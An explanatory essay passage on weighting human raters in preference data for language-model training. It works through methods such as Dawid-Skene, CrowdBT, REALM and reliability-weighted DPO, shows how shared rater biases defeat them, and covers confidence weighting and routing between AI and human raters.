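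Three raters with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% would get weights of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The two weaker raters have a combined weight of 0.81, so they can't outvote the best one, and the weighted vote is right 90% of the time. A simple majority is right only 79% of the time, because the weaker two overrule the best rater on 18% of pairs and are wrong in four fifths of those cases. The weights don't have to be exact. The weighted vote would come out the same even if the company estimated the best rater's accuracy at 70%.

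Dropping the two weaker raters would also give 90% here. Weighting does better than dropping raters when the weaker ones are accurate enough to correct the best one occasionally. With one rater at 0.9 and four at 0.7, the best rater alone is right 90% of the time, a simple majority 89% and the weighted vote 92%. Under these weights, the other four overrule the best rater only when they all agree.

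A single weight can't describe a susceptible rater when one answer has a misleading cue, because the rater's accuracy depends on which answer has it. In the earlier statistical model, the strongly susceptible rater chose the answer with the cue 95% of the time when it was better and 73% of the time when it was worse. This rater's vote for the answer with the cue is therefore weak evidence and should get a weight of 0.26. A vote against it should get a weight of 1.74, because the rater rarely rejects that answer unless the other one is better. A resistant rater's vote gets a weight of 1.00 either way.

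### Estimating reliability without known answers

Companies seldom know how accurate their raters are. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a procedure that estimates it from the labels alone, provided that several people have judged the same items. For pairs of answers, it works as follows:

1. Guess which answer is better in each pair, for example by majority vote.
2. Score each rater by how often their labels match the guesses.
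3. Turn the scores into weights and use them to recalculate the probability that each answer is better.
4. Score the raters again using these probabilities, and repeat until the figures stop changing.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, give the full version of the method for preference data. The method uses three labels (first answer better, second better, tie) and estimates a confusion matrix for each rater, which is a table of how often they give each label when each one is true. A rater who avoids committing, for instance, often chooses a tie when one answer is better. Each round of estimation fits the labels at least as well as the last, but the procedure may settle on a solution that is not the best.

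For the three raters above, the first majority vote would give estimated accuracies of 82%, 76% and 76%. With enough pairs, many more rounds bring these estimates close to the true 90%, 60% and 60%. This is possible because the raters' accuracies can be worked out from how often they agree. The best rater agrees with each of the others on 58% of pairs, and those two agree with each other on 52%. The earlier formula linking agreement to accuracy gives one equation for each of these three rates, which is enough to solve for the three accuracies. Both the formula and the procedure assume that raters make mistakes independently.

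CrowdBT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues published in 2013, combines this idea with the Bradley-Terry formula. In the notation of Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, the probability that rater k prefers A to B is

q_k × σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − q_k) × σ(r(B) − r(A)).

Here q_k is the probability that rater k reports the preference the scores imply rather than its opposite. If A scores two points higher than B, the standard formula predicts that a rater will choose A 88% of the time. CrowdBT predicts 80% for a rater with q = 0.9, 50% for q = 0.5 and 20% for q = 0.1. Training estimates the scores and every q_k together.

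CrowdBT doesn't need several labels for the same pair, because a rater who prefers A to C can be compared with others who preferred A to B and B to C. But it was built to rank a fixed list of items, and in most preference data each answer appears in only one comparison. Comparing raters on such data requires scores from a reward model that generalises from one text to another.

### When most raters make the same mistake

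Both methods score raters by how closely they agree with the others, which fails if most raters share a bias. Suppose five raters judge 100 pairs, half of which contain a misleading cue. Three raters follow the cue every time, two never do, and all five are right on the other 50 pairs.

| | Three misled raters | Two resistant raters |
|---|---|---|
| Right on misleading pairs | 0% | 100% |
| Right on other pairs | 100% | 100% |
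| True accuracy | 50% | 100% |
| Agreement with the majority | 100% | 50% |

The majority is wrong on every misleading pair, so the first round scores the misled raters at 100% and the resistant ones at 50%. The misled raters then get all the weight and the resistant ones none. The second round produces the same labels, and the procedure stops. Weighting makes the wrong labels look certain and hides the 3–2 splits, which were a sign that something might be wrong with those 50 pairs.

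If two raters followed the cue and three resisted it, the same procedure would score everyone correctly. The result depends on which group is larger on the misleading pairs, even if those pairs are rare. With ten misleading pairs in 100 and the original five raters, the misled three would score 100% and the resistant two 90%. Their scores would be closer, but the misled raters would still outvote the other two whenever they disagreed.

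A few known answers don't necessarily help. If the company fixed the correct labels for ten of the 50 misleading pairs and ran the procedure on all 100, the misled raters would still score 90% and the resistant ones 60%. The company would do better to score raters on the ten known pairs alone, as it would with a trap test. Without known answers, estimating reliability separately for misleading pairs wouldn't help either, because the resistant raters would never agree with the majority on those pairs and would look like people who always choose the worse answer.

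### Results with human labels

Huang and colleagues tested the Dawid-Skene approach on human preference data. They estimated which answer was better in each pair, dropped the estimated ties, and gave the remaining pairs more weight in training if reliable raters agreed on them. They trained two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on MultiPref and on HelpSteer2's disagreement data, using direct preference optimisation and two related methods. The baseline used the same training but counted every rater equally.

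The gains were mostly modest. For Llama 3 trained on MultiPref with direct preference optimisation, weighting raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of conversational answers, rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. The other model, Qwen2.5, gained about one point on AlpacaEval 2 and lost one on Arena-Hard. Gains were larger with SimPO, a training method that did badly on some datasets without weighting. On HelpSteer2, for example, weighting raised Llama 3's Arena-Hard score from 6.1% to 26.1%, still below the 36.9% it scored before the experiment.

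It is unclear how much of this improvement came from identifying better raters. HelpSteer2 doesn't record who gave each label, so Huang and colleagues used a label's position in the list as a stand-in for the rater's identity, and most results still improved. They argue that labels in different positions were given in systematically different ways. The improvement may also have come from dropping more pairs as ties, 29% of MultiPref instead of 12%, which left the model with fewer and probably clearer pairs to train on. Training an unweighted model after dropping the same number of closely split pairs would help separate the two effects.

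The reliability scores depend on a rater's willingness to call ties as well as on accuracy. They average a rater's success over the three labels, so someone who always recognises the better answer but never calls a tie scores at most 67%. The average score in MultiPref was 65%. Some raters scored below 40%, mainly because they had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate.

The real raters in this experiment probably shared some mistakes, but there were no known answers to check their labels against. The test scores wouldn't reveal shared mistakes either, since both benchmarks rely on AI judges that may score the same features highly. In the example with five raters, the method would give the wrong label on a misleading pair about 67% as much weight as a unanimous label, compared with 58% if all five raters had equal weight.

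Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, had reference labels to compare with, though for classification instead of preferences. Their method trains a language model and estimates the raters' reliability at the same time. With K possible labels, the probability that rater i gives a particular label is

β_i × (the model's probability for that label) + (1 − β_i) / K.

A rater with β = 1 labels as the model predicts, and one with β = 0 guesses. During training, a rater whose labels the model can't predict gets a lower β, which reduces that rater's influence on the model.

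The researchers used four sets of labels from real people. The table shows how often a 250-million-parameter model matched the reference labels on test data when it had access to every rater's label.

| Task | All labels, unweighted | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting personal attacks | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Rating toxicity | 70.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 73.1% |
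| Judging film reviews | 88.2% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 89.3% |
| Naming emotions | 61.3% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 61.5% |

Weighting helped on the first three tasks but made no real difference on the fourth, where trained raters of similar quality had labelled the data. This fits the argument that choosing between raters helps only as much as the raters differ. Raters in the first three tasks differed more than a company's raters normally would, because Ghiasvand and colleagues built each pool from the workers who agreed most and least with the reference labels. For personal attacks, they took the 150 who agreed most and the 150 who agreed least from a group of 4,048.

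REALM also works when each item has only one label, where majority voting and Dawid-Skene can't be used. Accuracy on personal attacks rose there from 84.7% to 92.4%. Most preference data have one label per pair, so this is the more relevant result. However, a low-agreement worker in these datasets could be careless, confused or hostile, and nobody tested whether workers were misled by the same cue. If the reference labels came from a majority of the crowd, a bias shared by most workers would count as correct.

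### Simulated raters, and what fixes the direction

Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated a case in which most raters are usually wrong, with one rater right 90% of the time and two right 10% of the time. On a set of two-option questions about everyday physics, only 37% of the labels were correct. A 780-million-parameter model trained on these labels without weighting the raters reached 26% accuracy, well below the 50% expected from guessing. With REALM it reached 76%, close to the 78% it achieved with correct labels. When all three raters labelled every question, a 250-million-parameter model reached 65% with REALM and 35% with Dawid-Skene.

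The labels alone can't explain this success, because most of them were wrong. The language model had probably learned enough about everyday physics before the experiment, independently of the raters, to favour the right answers slightly, and training then gave more weight to the rater whose labels matched those answers. But the simulated raters made their mistakes at random, without favouring long or confident answers. If raters were misled by a cue that the model also favoured, such as length, training would give more weight to the misled raters.

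Hosseini and colleagues studied the same problem in its purest form, with simulated experts who prefer the opposite of what is right. Their method multiplies the difference in score by a trust value for each expert, α_k:

P(expert k prefers A to B) = σ(α_k × (r(A) − r(B))).

A positive α_k means training follows the expert, a value near zero means it mostly ignores them, and a negative value means it reverses their choices. Reversing an expert's choices can recover information that ignoring them would lose. But if every score and every trust value changes sign, their products stay the same and the formula fits the data equally well. The labels alone are therefore not enough to distinguish reliable experts from those who are consistently wrong.

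Hosseini and colleagues start training with all scores at zero and equal trust in every expert, so the larger group determines the direction of the first steps. Training found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable experts and one reversed expert. It never did with one reliable expert and three reversed ones, because it treated the three as reliable and reversed the choices of the only expert who was right. When scores started at large random values, training succeeded in only 36% of runs with a reliable majority. On four simulated control tasks, such as opening a door with a robot arm, the method produced better behaviour than equal weighting, but only in tests where most experts were reliable.

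The three reversed experts share their errors, but in a more extreme way than misled raters would. A rater who falls for confident answers is wrong on only some pairs. The closest case in the simulations is an expert who reverses half of their choices at random. With three reliable colleagues, that expert got a trust value near zero or slightly above it, so training largely ignored their correct labels too. A misled rater's correct labels would be easy to identify if the company knew which pairs contained the cue.

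Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, avoid relying on a majority by using two models of different quality. Some chat services occasionally show users two answers to their own question and ask which is better. Cai and Li propose taking one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's answer with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η does so with probability

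1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2).

Cai and Li estimate each user's attentiveness, η, from their record of choices and remove users below a threshold, though the same estimate could serve as a weight. A user with η = 0 picks at random and one with η = 1 is fully attentive. Choices alone can't determine both η and μ, the probability that a fully attentive user picks a given response. For example, μ = 0.6 with η = 1 and μ = 1 with η = 0.2 both give a 60% chance of picking that response. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few dozen comparisons to estimate μ.

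A company needs many choices from each user to distinguish a fully attentive user from one who picks at random. For a 10% risk of error either way, it needs about 160 choices if μ is 0.6 and about 40 if μ is 0.7.

In the model, careless users err at random, so it doesn't account for users who are misled. If the stronger language model also writes longer answers, a user who always picks the longer answer would choose the stronger model nearly every time and look exceptionally attentive. The company could reduce this problem by using pairs of answers similar in length and tone.

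### Weighting comparisons instead of raters

Even a good rater gets some pairs wrong, so several methods weight each comparison rather than each rater. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, use the CrowdBT formula but replace the rater's q_k with a separate weight for each comparison. A label with weight 1 is used as given, one with weight 0.5 has no effect, and one with weight 0 is reversed. Training starts with every weight at 1. The algorithm then lowers the weight of any label that the trained model strongly contradicts, continues training, and repeats. A penalty for lowering weights keeps most of them at exactly 1.

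A single label gives limited evidence of whether it was recorded accurately or flipped. Even if the true scores were known, a test to distinguish the two would be wrong 27% of the time when the better answer leads by one point, and 12% when it leads by two. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the worse answer wins at these same rates even without flipping. Low weights are therefore least trustworthy on difficult comparisons, where a surprising label may only reflect how close the answers are.

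Luo and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 20,000 comparisons after flipping some of the labels at random. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred each model's answers to those of a model trained by ordinary direct preference optimisation on the unflipped labels. A score of 50% means the judge preferred the two models' answers equally often.

| Labels flipped | Ordinary training | Corrected for the known flip rate | Weighted comparisons |
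|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9% | 49.4% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 40.0% | 55.1% |

Another recent method, PLC-DPO, did about as well, averaging 54.0% against 54.1%. Weighting also helped when no labels were flipped (52.8%), so part of its advantage did not come from correcting the added errors. It also identified the flips imprecisely, lowering the weights of about 30% of the flipped labels and 11–13% of the others.

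Random flips are easier to correct for than systematic ones. In a separate simulation with numerical data, Luo and colleagues also made flips depend on a feature unrelated to true quality, much like a misleading cue. They measured the angle between each method's learned preference and the true one. Ordinary training had an average error of 0.591, weighting reduced this to 0.566, and training on correct labels would have given 0.153. Weighting therefore closed only about 6% of the gap. It did better on a measure that includes the preference's strength as well as its direction, reducing the error from 0.666 to 0.526.

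The reason is much the same as with the five raters. The algorithm identifies suspicious labels by comparing them with a model already trained on those labels. Luo and colleagues note that flips tied to a feature can pull this first model in the wrong direction even if only a minority of labels are flipped, and later rounds then stay close to that model. All the methods in the simulation also had clean data for tuning, which a company might not have.

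Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *Robust reinforcement learning from corrupted human feedback*, discount labels by adding a correction term to each comparison. They penalise the term's size so that most corrections stay at zero. According to Luo and colleagues, the method's theory assumes that the share of bad labels shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. That might hold for rare accidents, but raters who share a bias would keep producing wrong labels at the same rate. In the simulation with flips tied to a feature, a similar correction reduced the error in direction only to 0.580.

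Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When human preferences flip*, come closer to modelling a cue by using features of the comparison to predict the chance that its label is flipped. If length were one of the features, training could discount choices in favour of long answers. Luo and colleagues point out that the method gives correct results only if the model of the flips is correct. To find out how much of the preference for length is a mistake, a company would still need questions with known answers or a controlled experiment.

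### Weighting by stated confidence

Asking raters how sure they are takes much less work than estimating their reliability. If a rater's stated confidence equals their chance of being right, it can replace p in the formula for the best weight. A choice made with 90% confidence would then get a weight of 2.20 and one made with 60% confidence a weight of 0.41, regardless of who made it.

Bahrami and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally Interacting Minds*, showed how sharing confidence can help or harm a pair of people. Their participants judged which of two brief displays contained a patch of slightly higher contrast. When the two members of a pair disagreed, they talked and made a joint decision. Pairs with similar eyesight for the task did better than their better member, but very unequal pairs did worse. The researchers explained this with a model in which partners share how confident they feel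 but don't adjust for who is generally more accurate. If s₁ and s₂ are the two members' sensitivities, the pair's sensitivity is

(s₁ + s₂) / √2.

When two people weight their judgments by confidence, the pair is more sensitive than its better member only if the weaker member has more than about 41% of the better one's sensitivity. Below that, the weaker member's unjustified confidence does more harm than their information does good. With ideal weights, the pair's sensitivity would be √(s₁² + s₂²), where s₁ and s₂ are the members' individual sensitivities, and would never fall below the better member's. A company can therefore use confidence as a weight only if it means the same thing for every rater.

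Evidence from tasks closer to rating is discouraging. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were right only 55% of the time, so their proper weight is 0.20. Weighting them as if they were right 90% of the time would give them 2.20, eleven times as much. A company could correct for general overconfidence by checking each rater's confidence against known answers. But a confident tone or a plausible argument may raise confidence specifically on the pairs where the rater is wrong, and a correction based on ordinary pairs would miss this.

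Confidence seems to indicate how stable a choice is, since participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their strong preferences more often than their slight ones. If they departed from their stable preferences only at random, their strong labels matched those preferences about 85% of the time and their slight labels about 71%, so a strong label would deserve roughly twice the weight of a slight one. This weighting would help with random error but not with a consistent preference for long answers.

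Huang and colleagues tried a simple version on MultiPref, where raters had recorded their confidence. They removed the least confident labels before training Llama 3. Its Arena-Hard win rate rose from 43.7% to 45.2%, and its length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.6% to 36.1%, but the uncorrected score fell from 39.5% to 38.7%. Using estimated reliability instead gave better results on all three measures. The labels and confidence ratings came from humans, but again there were no known answers to show whether confident raters were right more often.

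A company can also use confidence to decide who should judge an item. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind combined AI and human ratings in a fact-checking task based on the AI rater's confidence. The combined ratings were more accurate than those from people or the AI alone.

Routing of this kind works only if people do better than the AI on the claims where the AI is unsure. Suppose an AI rater is confident on 70% of claims and right on 95% of those, but right on only 60% of the rest. Alone, it is right 84.5% of the time. Sending the remaining claims to people raises the total to 89% if people are right on 75% of them, but lowers it to 83% if those claims are also hard for people and they are right on only 55%. The AI's confident errors never reach a person, so the company still has to check a sample of the confident verdicts.

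The DeepMind researchers also gave people an AI assistant for the fact-checking, which made them more accurate. People relied on the assistant too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. When they saw only search results and evidence, their trust better matched how often the assistant was right.
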